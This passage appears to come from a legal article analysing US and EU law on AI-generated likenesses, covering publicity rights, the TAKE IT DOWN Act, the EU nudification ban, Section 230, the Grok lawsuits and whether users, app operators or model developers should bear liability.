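| Harm | Does a publicity claim fit? | Who could sue | What they could recover |
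|---|---|---|---|
| Lost licensing income | Yes | The performer and, in some states, a record company with exclusive rights | The fee that permission would have cost, and often the defendant's profits |
| False endorsement | Yes | The person shown, but not the customers who were misled | The same, and in many states something for distress |
| Sexual humiliation | Rarely, unless someone sells the image or advertises with it | The person depicted | Little, if the award follows market value |
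| Fraud by cloned voice | Poorly | The person imitated, but not the person who lost the money | Little, because the person imitated has usually lost nothing |
| Political deception | Poorly, because the clip is usually non-commercial and often protected speech | The politician, but not the voters | Little, because officials rarely sell endorsements |
| Distress to the families of the dead | Only in states where the right survives death | Whoever now owns the right | A licence fee or a fixed sum, but nothing for grief |

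The right of publicity fits fraud badly because fraud usually has two victims. If a criminal clones a student's voice, telephones his grandmother and persuades her to send $9,000 for bail, she loses the money, but nobody has used her identity. The student might have a claim in California, where a benefit to the criminal could be enough to support one, but an award to him would not repay her.

The families of the dead have a similar problem, because a right that passes like property may not go to the person grieving. In October 2025 Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. He had reportedly left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation, so the foundation would presumably have to bring any claim. The family of an unknown Californian would have no claim, since the state's right after death covers only people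 whose identities have commercial value.

### Why a valid claim may be worth little

States limit publicity claims in two ways that affect private people differently. New York limits claims to uses for advertising or trade, so an unknown woman can sue a shop that puts her in an advertisement but not a classmate who posts a cruel fake of her for fun. Ohio protects only identities that have commercial value, so there she might lose even against the shop.

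Even if someone whose likeness has no commercial value has a claim, the damages may be tiny where courts base them on market price. Mundy-Jackson asks what remedy such a person would have. A woman might recover almost nothing for a fake nude photograph of her, even if she lost a job because of it.

The person who made the fake may also be impossible to find or unable to pay. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability* that makers of deepfakes are extremely hard to identify and usually "judgment proof", meaning too poor to pay an award. A victim who has only a username may have to sue an unnamed defendant, then subpoena the platform and the internet provider in turn. If the defendant turns out to be abroad, an American judgment may be almost worthless. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that holding users liable is bound to fail, but that goes too far for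 cases like Case C, in which the victim knows who sent the picture.

Cost is a problem even when the use is plainly commercial. De Lima (2026), in *Can the Right of Publicity Survive AI?*, writes that detecting a use, tracing it and obtaining a remedy costs more than almost any individual claim is worth. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of identifying the man who used her face, an 80% chance of winning if she does, and a 50% chance of collecting the award. Her overall chance of being paid is

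0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

California's minimum award of $750 is then worth $150 to her on average, less than the $405 fee for filing a case in federal court. The state also makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, but this helps her only if the man has money, and if she loses she must pay his lawyers. The calculation is very different for a star like Bette Midler, who could identify a solvent advertising agency and won $400,000 from it.

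### The former colleague under two California laws

Sexual fakes are the largest group of cases with these problems, though good counts are scarce. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a 464% rise in pornographic deepfake videos between 2022 and 2023, but that count is old and leaves out still images and pictures sent privately. Surveys can include those, and in a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection charity, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been the target of a deepfake nude.

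Suppose the man in Case C and the former colleague whose sexual image he made and shared both live in California. California's publicity statute, Section 3344, would not help her because he did not use her likeness in a product or to advertise or sell anything.

She would do a little better with California's judge-made claim, which covers uses that benefit the defendant "commercially or otherwise". Her lawyer could argue that revenge is a benefit and that her distress is an injury. But judges developed the claim for people whose identities others had exploited for gain, and she could not count on them to extend it to uses motivated by spite.

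California also has a statute on sexual fakes, section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, which the legislature strengthened from January 2026. It covers anyone who creates a sexual fake of a person and intentionally discloses it, if he knows or reasonably should know that the person did not consent. The former colleague doesn't have to show that her face has a market price or that the creator made money. He can't defend himself by saying he labelled the picture as fake.

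She can recover damages for her distress or instead choose a fixed award of between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if he acted with malice. The court can also make him pay her legal fees. She already knows who he is, so on the earlier assumptions her chance of being paid rises to 0.4, and an award of $50,000 is worth $20,000 on average. A lawyer might take that case without upfront payment.

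Every state now has a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and most also cover AI fakes. But some of these laws carry only criminal penalties, so the victim depends on a prosecutor to act.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

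The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. An obviously artificial picture can still humiliate someone, but publishing it is not a crime under the Act. The man in Case C could be prosecuted if the image is realistic and a court counts sending it to a few acquaintances as publishing, a word the Act does not define.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had a separate duty to remove a nonconsensual intimate image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the duty as applying broadly to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' material. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek $53,088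 for each violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

This procedure spares the victim most of the burdens of a lawsuit. She does not have to find out who posted the image or prove how it harmed her. If the platform does nothing, she can complain on an FTC website. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* notes that one complaint can establish a violation if it shows that she made a valid request and the image is still online.

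But the Act gives her no right to sue for damages, and any penalty the platform pays goes to the government. The removal duty would not help the former colleague if the man sent the image by email, because the Act excludes email services. The duty also does not cover the app that made the picture, unless the app itself publishes such images.

The Act has no counter-notice for users and no special penalty for false requests, weaknesses that the NO FAKES bill partly avoids. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a platform with 48 hours to decide will probably remove almost anything that looks intimate. The risk to political speech is smaller than under the NO FAKES bill, because a request must concern an intimate image. The satirical clip of the senator in Case B, for example, would not qualify.

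### Rules against fraud and impersonation

Fraud law protects people who are cheated out of money, so it covers the grandmother whom publicity law leaves out. Under the federal wire fraud statute, the caller who deceived her can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court that convicts him must generally order him to repay her. The statute applies no matter whose voice he copied or whether that voice has commercial value.

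Telephone rules help in some cases. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial" voice cover AI-cloned voices. People who receive such calls without consenting can often sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the rules. The FCC also fined the political consultant behind the fake Joe Biden robocalls in New Hampshire $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. The fine did not depend on whether Biden had a publicity right or whether the voters had lost anything.

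The impersonation rule the FTC adopted in 2024 covers people who pose as a business or government agency, but not those who pose as a relative. In March 2025, the FTC reported that Americans had lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024. It did not say how much of that involved cloned voices, and many of these scams need no AI.

The grandmother has a much better claim under these rules than under publicity law, but she may still not get her $9,000 back, because none of them solves the problem of a criminal who is anonymous or abroad. A bank that delays the transfer and calls her would probably help her more than a new right over voices.

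### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union now bans AI "nudification" tools like the one the man in Case C used. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

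The new provision, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering an existing image does not count as "manipulation" if it exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and does not change the nature of any sexual activity. Brightening a nude photograph, for example, is therefore not a violation.

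Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the final EU ban also covers some systems that nobody designed to make such images. Providers must have adequate safeguards against these images before they put a system on the EU market. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The final ban is broader than the one The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* described when politicians agreed on it, which covered tools whose "primary purpose" was to make such images. That version would have resembled Tennessee's tool clause and would not have covered most general-purpose models.

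If the former colleague lived in Europe, the ban could stop a company from offering the app to the man. It probably would not apply to the man himself, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The fine is a public penalty, so it would not compensate her. To hold him responsible, she would have to rely on national criminal law or a civil claim.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to judge the ban, but it may fail against sites like these. A fine of 7% of turnover is a much more serious threat to a large AI company with offices in Europe than to an anonymous operator who can move the same app to a new address.

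### Denmark's right over one's own likeness

Denmark is considering a right that is much closer to the NO FAKES bill. Its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier draft set the date at 1 July 2026.

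That draft placed the right in Denmark's Copyright Act and, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), had two parts. One protected everyone's appearance and voice against realistic imitations that others publish. The other protected performers against realistic digital copies of their performances. Neither part required the person to be famous or the publisher to make money. The protection would last 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

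The main benefit for an unknown person would be a simpler complaint to a platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who reports illegal content must explain why it is illegal, which is difficult if the law has no clear rule against the fake. Under the Danish proposal, she could say that the clip realistically imitates her and that she did not agree to it. A platform that ignored valid notices could be fined. Under the plan reported in The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025), the person who posted the clip would not face a fine or prison but might owe compensation.

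Satire, parody, and political or social criticism would remain lawful, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports an exception for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The user in Case B might therefore have to argue about how many voters would believe that the senator had auctioned her vote, and what harm that belief could do. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Someone once turned a selfie of hers into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told B.T. that she found it a serious intrusion, even if the video carried a satire label.

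The proposed right would also apply only in Denmark. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, said that under the 2025 plan a platform could remove a clip in Denmark and still show it in other countries.

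## Whom current law can hold liable

A person who finds an unauthorised replica of herself may be able to sue the user who requested it, the app operator, the model developer or the platform. Defendants can be directly liable for their own violations or secondarily liable for helping, inducing or profiting from someone else's. A company that had little to do with the finished replica usually faces only secondary liability, which courts have rarely applied to publicity rights.

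### The user

A claim against the user is nearly always direct, because he chose whose likeness to generate and usually published the result. The plaintiff has to prove the ordinary elements of her state's law, which are the same whether or not he used an AI tool.

States differ on what someone who uses a person's likeness must have known to be liable. California's section 3344 covers only knowing uses, while New York's statute requires knowledge only for punitive damages. Suppose a New York shop buys an AI-made clip from a freelancer and advertises with it, believing that the woman in it agreed to appear. If she did not, the shop still owes her compensation.

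An operator may also sue its own users. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a man who had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of adults and children. A contract between an operator and a user can settle which of them pays for a lawsuit, but it cannot bar claims by people who never signed it.

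### The app operator

An operator is directly liable if it uses a person's identity for its own purposes. Kyland Young makes that claim about Reface's catalogue, and the two voice actors make it about Lovo's menu. If an app simply accepts whatever customers upload, the plaintiff will probably have to rely on secondary liability, which requires showing that a customer broke the law and that the operator was sufficiently involved.

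*Perfect 10 v. Cybernet Ventures* (2002) is an early example. Cybernet sold customers access to a network of pornographic websites, some of which showed models and celebrities without permission. It reviewed the sites, gave them rules about content and paid them for the customers they brought in. Perfect 10, a magazine that had acquired its models' publicity rights, sued. A federal judge in California found that the magazine would probably succeed in showing that Cybernet had aided and abetted the sites' violations of publicity rights, and granted a preliminary injunction.

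Perfect 10 later made the same argument against Visa and other companies that processed payments for such sites. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2007 because it saw no clear authority that California recognises this kind of liability for publicity claims. The court thought that even if California did, liability would require active participation in the violation.

Under California's general rule on aiding and abetting, a defendant must know of the particular wrong and give substantial help. An operator that only suspects some customers of cloning singers' voices does not know enough. It faces a much greater risk of liability if a singer sends it a letter with the offending advertisement attached and it keeps making clips for the customer responsible. Such an operator resembles Cybernet more than Visa because it generates the cloned voice.

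### What courts borrow from copyright

With so few publicity decisions to rely on, lawyers argue from three Supreme Court cases about copyright.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that a company that sells a product with substantial lawful uses is not liable merely because some buyers will infringe. Many Betamax owners were only recording a programme to watch later, which the Court held was lawful.

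*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software that people could use lawfully but mostly used to copy music and films. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for infringement, and they earned more from advertising as copying increased. The Court held that a company that promotes infringement is liable for it even if its product has lawful uses. The companies' failure to develop filters supported the finding of intent, but the Court noted that this failure alone would not have been enough.

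The most recent case, *Cox v. Sony Music*, concerns a company's liability when it knows who is infringing. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability, or liability for helping an infringer, now requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

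All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but they disagreed about why. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

*Cox* helps the operators of general-purpose AI tools. In 2024, Geddes argued that they could not easily rely on *Sony*, because Sony lost control of its video recorders once it sold them, while an operator can still block prompts or change its model. But Cox also kept control, since it could disconnect subscribers at any time, and the Court did not hold it liable for failing to do so. The comparison with Cox is weaker for an operator that makes the infringing copy itself, because Cox only carried data.

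These cases interpret federal copyright law, so they do not bind courts on publicity rights, which come from state law. A California judge could follow *Cox* and require intent, or keep the state's rule that knowledge and substantial help are enough. Illinois already has a statute similar to California's rule. *Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, under which a defendant is liable, even without knowledge, if it can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Courts have rarely applied that rule to publicity claims.

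### The model developer

A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model usually hasn't offered any particular person's likeness, so a direct claim against it is weak. A secondary claim is also weak, because the developer may know who operates an app built on the model but nothing about that operator's customers. The plaintiff's claims are stronger if the developer advertised imitations or built the model to imitate her. Tennessee's tool clause targets such models, and the NO FAKES bill would shield most general-purpose ones.

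Some plaintiffs therefore argue that an AI model is a defective product. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that a model without basic safeguards has a design defect, meaning that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided foreseeable harm. The plaintiff would have to show what safeguard was missing and that it would have prevented the image, but not that the developer wanted anyone to misuse the model or used her likeness commercially. Courts disagree about whether software is a "product", and product liability law has mostly compensated physical injuries, so humiliation alone may not be enough.

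### The platform and Section 230

Several states protect platforms because they may host an advertisement or clip that no one at the company has looked at. Under section 3344, a medium that runs an unlawful advertisement is liable only if it knew the use was unauthorised. Arkansas exempts social media platforms unless they have "actual or constructive knowledge", where constructive knowledge means awareness of facts that make the misuse apparent.

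Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, tested that rule after scammers used his name and face in Facebook advertisements for cannabis-derived products. In June 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let his claim against Facebook's owner, Meta, proceed. *Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward* (Volokh, 2026) quotes the judges' reasons. The deciding fact was that one advertisement linked to a counterfeit Fox News page. Without that link, it would not have been enough that the endorsement was odd for a lifelong opponent of cannabis and that Meta had run similar fake endorsements before.

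The federal shield known as Section 230 can end a case before a court reaches what the platform knew. It applies if three things are true:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material.
3. Someone else provided the material.

AI companies have the most trouble with the third condition. In *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the material. Under that definition, a user and a company can both be content providers for the same clip. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. For example, a website keeps its protection if it corrects the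 spelling in a user's libel, but not if it adds a libellous sentence.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings that Judge Richard Seeborg in California issued on 24 March 2026 about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that misused their likenesses. Seeborg dismissed the claims because the scammers alone had chosen to use those likenesses and Meta's tools were neutral. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the misleading text and generated images. Seeborg held that such text "is still the creation of Meta", even though scammers had prompted it, so Section 230 did not protect the company at that stage. He later dismissed *Bouck*, in June, because federal securities law barred the state claims.

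Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover what a chatbot writes, according to Reason. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that no court has explicitly extended the law's protection to generative AI output.

An app that turns a photograph of someone into a nude image has a weak argument for protection. The user supplied the photograph and the idea, but the app made the naked body, which is the unlawful part. A voice app has a stronger argument if the customer uploads the recordings, types every word and decides to use the result in advertising. But the app still made the sound, so under Seeborg's reasoning it is probably a creator.

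Losing immunity can change what a plaintiff has to prove, but it does not by itself make a company liable. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that in a false-advertising case, a company that counts as the advertisement's creator may be directly liable. The plaintiff would then not have to prove knowledge, as a secondary claim requires. In a right-of-publicity case, the plaintiff would still have to show that the company used her identity in a way her state's law forbids.

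### Is publicity law "intellectual property"?

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state publicity law is included.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the magazine sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites with stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit read Section 230's intellectual property exception as covering only federal law, because state laws vary too much and Congress had not meant each state to decide how much protection internet companies get. In the western states within the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 therefore blocks a publicity claim against an internet company over material that someone else created.

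The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (Hardiman, 2021). A security camera in a New York shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority held that a state law can be a law "pertaining to intellectual property". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity From State Right of Publicity* notes that the judges surveyed dictionaries and found that most definitions of "intellectual property" included the right of publicity. Because of this holding, Huckabee's case depended on Meta's knowledge.

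The Third Circuit's reading fits the statute's text better, since "any law" does not ordinarily mean "any federal law". The Supreme Court has not resolved the split, however, so the same advertisement can support a claim in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles.

A plaintiff in the West can avoid *CCBill* by showing that the platform helped create the material. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over investment scams that used his likeness. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts of the federal court in San José let him try to prove that Meta itself had misappropriated it. Forrest alleged that Meta earned more from the advertisements because he was in them, and Pitts thought this could satisfy California's requirement that the defendant gain an advantage (Claims Journal, 2024). Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* also describes a factual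 dispute over whether Meta's automated tools had helped produce the advertisements.

### The lawsuits over Grok

The usual distinctions between defendants matter less in the lawsuits over Grok, because xAI developed the model, ran the chatbot and owned X, the social network that displayed the images. X users could tag Grok under someone's photograph with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result publicly. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that X opened image generation to all users in December 2025 and xAI restricted it on 8 January 2026.

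Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI* lists nine claims, including negligence and design defect. According to The Verge, her complaint tries to avoid Section 230 by calling Grok's output "xAI's own creation". Much the same argument later succeeded against Meta in *Bouck*.

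xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking X's terms of service, which require users to bring their lawsuits there. A New York judge denied her request for an immediate order against further images. By July he had decided to send her case to Texas and refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In Texas, St. Clair called xAI's suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*.

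The main proposed class action is before Judge Pitts, who is also hearing Forrest's case. The first plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, posted a clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and the next day found a version Grok had altered to show her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the altered image stayed up for three days and more than a hundred people saw it. She alleges that xAI's published instructions to Grok placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" by default, and that the company later tried to profit by limiting the feature to paying users.

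Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that her suit includes claims for appropriation of likeness and for violation of California's publicity statute, Section 3344. *CCBill* binds Pitts, so the plaintiff can't rely on the intellectual property exception and must show that xAI at least partly created the image. Section 3344 also requires her to show that xAI used her likeness in products or in selling. She can argue that the image was Grok's product, or that it advertised Grok to everyone who saw it, but xAI didn't choose her and may say that it gained nothing from her in particular.

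Pitts let the plaintiffs remain anonymous, and in late September he refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that the three plaintiffs who used X accepted its terms when they clicked "Got it" on a notice. The rulings in both cases have so far dealt with procedure and temporary relief, and no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects Grok's images.

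Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on 23 November 2026 without relying on publicity law. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that releasing the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Because these claims concern the companies' own promises and decisions, the states do not need to prove that anyone's likeness was used commercially. X's safety team replied that it prohibits the images at issue and that users had deliberately evaded its protections.

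### When the developer and the operator are strangers

xAI could switch off Grok's image editing because it ran the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, has no such control over the copies and may never learn which operators use them.

This makes the developer's position much more like Sony's in the Betamax case. The developer provides no continuing service that it could withdraw from a known wrongdoer, and it usually receives any letter from the person depicted too late to act on it. A court that requires knowledge of a particular violation, or intent to cause one, would rarely hold the developer secondarily liable. *Grokster* would still apply if the developer had promoted the model as a way to imitate real people.

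Section 230 may give the developer little protection, because the model is its own work and the claim is about releasing it. A website that hosts models uploaded by others has a better argument for immunity. A hobbyist who trains a copy to depict one actress and shares it is more exposed to liability than either, because he knows whose likeness he chose and his version has few other uses. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, he has tailored his version to the violation.

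One lawsuit now tests how far the original developer's responsibility extends. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images made from photographs of them as minors. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the group also sued Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, defective design, public nuisance and producing child sexual abuse material.

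According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained an early version of its model on a dataset containing explicit material and released it with protections that other developers could bypass. They also allege that the company later strengthened its safeguards, then weakened them after users complained. If true, this helps them show that a safer design was available. They must still connect Stability AI's choices to their own images, even though other people may have altered the model before anyone used it to make those images. These claims do not require a publicity right, and because they concern children, a ruling for the plaintiffs might not extend to an adult singer whose voice someone has cloned.

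### The singer's advertisement from end to end

In Case A, a drinks company cloned a singer's voice for an advertisement. Suppose that the singer lives in California, that the voice-cloning app runs on another company's general-purpose model, and that the drinks company paid the video platform to show the advertisement.

She has a strong, direct claim against the drinks company. The employee uploaded her recordings as part of his job, so the company is legally responsible for what he did, and the upload is good evidence that the company meant to copy her. Her safest claim is the judge-made one from *Midler*, which covers imitated voices.

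The app's operator did not offer her voice or advertise with it. Its fee from the drinks company is an advantage, but probably too remote from her identity to make the operator directly liable. She would need to show that the operator aided the violation, which is very difficult until she writes to it. If the operator then keeps producing advertisements for the same customer, she can argue that it knew of the violation and gave substantial help. The operator would cite *Cox* to argue that she must also prove intent. It would also raise Section 230, and she would cite *Bouck* to argue that the app created the sound.

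The model's developer is the hardest of the four to hold liable, because it supplied a tool with many lawful uses and had no contact with the drinks company. It would not learn of her complaint from her letter to the operator. If she also writes to the developer, it may be able to press the operator to act, but only if it still controls the operator's access to the model. If the operator downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can do almost nothing.

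Although the platform profited from the advertisement, *CCBill* protects it in California federal court unless its own tools helped make the advertisement. *Hepp* would remove that protection in Pennsylvania, but she would still have to show that the platform was responsible under whichever state's publicity law applied. A letter from her would put the platform on notice, whereas Huckabee had to infer knowledge from a fake news link. But if she has an account with the platform, its terms may require her to sue elsewhere, as X's did for St. Clair.

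## Whether users, app operators or model developers should pay

Under current law, the singer in Case A can probably make the drinks company pay. She can reach the app operator only after writing to it, and she has almost no claim against the model developer. Whether lawmakers should keep that arrangement depends on what liability is supposed to achieve. It compensates the person copied and gives someone a reason to prevent the next copy, but it can also suppress lawful speech. Six questions help to compare the possible defendants:

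- Who chose to copy this person?
- Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?
- Who knew enough about the context to tell a lawful replica from an unlawful one?
- Who profited?
- Who can pay?
- How much lawful speech would disappear if this party had to pay?

The clearest ground for blaming a party is that it chose to copy someone. A party that did not make that choice can still be liable if it could have prevented the copying cheaply, just as the owner of a swimming pool may have to fence it against uninvited children. Wealth is a weak reason by itself to make a party pay, although it strongly affects whom people sue. Geddes notes that the film studios in the Betamax case sued Sony rather than the people who made the recordings.

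### Users

The argument for making users pay starts with the choices they make. The man in Case C knew whose photograph he was uploading and that she had not agreed, and he decided who would see the result.

Some users choose much less of what they get. In an example from Geddes, someone asks an image model for a male superhero and gets the copyrighted Captain America. A shopkeeper who picks a stock narrator and unknowingly gets the radio host's voice is in the same position. A company may also encourage the requests it later condemns. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out that Elon Musk promoted the trend of using Grok to undress people. These examples show when a user should escape or share liability, but they do not help the man in Case C.

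Liability is less certain to deter users or compensate victims, because many users are hard to find or cannot pay. The victims in Cases A and C at least know whom to sue.

An operator's records would make other users easier to find. In the earlier example, a woman had a 20% chance of getting any money from the man who used her face. If records raised her chance of identifying him from 50% to 90%, her overall chance would be

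0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

She would be in a much better position than before but would still probably get nothing, because a record of who he is does not give him the money to pay her.

Holding users liable would probably deter lawful speech less than holding operators or developers liable, because users answer only for clips they decided to publish. The satirist in Case B can explain his joke to a court better than any company can. An amateur without a lawyer may still delete a lawful joke after one threatening letter, so he needs a defence he can raise cheaply. Making the operator pay instead would not protect him, since the operator has even less reason than he does to defend the joke.

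### App operators

An app operator can see the prompt, the uploaded file and the account, usually before the model produces anything, so it can prevent some harm very cheaply. Before cloning a voice, an app could display a random sentence, ask the speaker to read it aloud, and compare the reading with the uploaded recordings. The drinks company's employee has the singer's albums but cannot get the singer to read the sentence, so his request would be rejected.

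A user could cheat the check by cloning the voice in another app and having it read the sentence. The check would also exclude someone like Randy Travis, whose stroke damaged his speech, unless the operator accepted other proof of consent. But a check can be worth having even if some people get around it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call such minor obstacles "friction" and expect them to stop the large majority of people who make harmful fakes casually.

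The operator also profits from the copies its customers pay to make. It can object that a $20 subscription is tiny compared with the harm one advertisement may do, but it can buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers, as a carmaker does. People who clone only their own voices would then help pay for those who clone other people's. That is tolerable if the main cost is a consent check, but much less so if the operator must pay for any harm its customers cause.

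The case for operator liability is weakest where the lawfulness of a clip depends on context the operator cannot see. In Case B, the operator sees a request for a senator, a podium and an auction. It cannot tell whether the user will post the clip as a joke or send it to voters as news the night before an election. A studio with a signed licence from an actor may type the same prompt as someone without one. An operator's duties should therefore be limited to facts it can check without judging a message. It can ask whether a speaker agreed to a voice clone, detect many sexual images made from a photograph of a real person, and read a complaint about a particular customer.

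Records that help a woman identify the man who humiliated her can also help a senator identify a satirist. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recognise that traceability may discourage creativity and suggest limiting it to pictures and videos of real people, but that still includes most political satire. An operator should not have to disclose a user's name, or be free to, until a judge has found a probable violation.

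### Model developers

Only the developer decides how to build the original model. The developer can leave explicit pictures out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and the change carries over to every app built on that model. The developer may therefore be able to prevent some kinds of harm at less expense than users or app operators could.

With an open-weight model, however, anyone with the skill can undo the developer's safeguards by downloading the weights, training them further on explicit pictures, and releasing the result. Few teenagers could do this themselves, as defenders of developer liability point out, but one skilled person can do it and then run a simple app for thousands of them. Safeguards in the model deter people who build apps much more than people who use them.

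A developer also knows that some outputs will be misused, but not which ones. Similarly, a carmaker cannot predict who will crash but must still fit working brakes. The comparison is fair for realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, because there is rarely a good reason to make them. It is a poor comparison for ordinary likenesses, because a model that could not depict real people at all would be useless for biography, news illustration and satire.

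Requiring developers to fix an open-weight model after release would achieve little, because they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. But developers know this beforehand, which is a good reason to require careful testing before release.

Developers vary widely in profit and ability to pay. A large company that sells access to its model earns something from nearly every use, while a university group that gives a model away may earn nothing. If both had to pay for all the harm done with their models, the university group would probably stop releasing models and the company would raise its prices.

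### The proposal to treat developers as manufacturers

In a 2026 *North Carolina Law Review* article, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues make a detailed case for developer liability. They want courts to apply the law on unsafe products to companies whose AI tools make sexual deepfakes, without waiting for new legislation.

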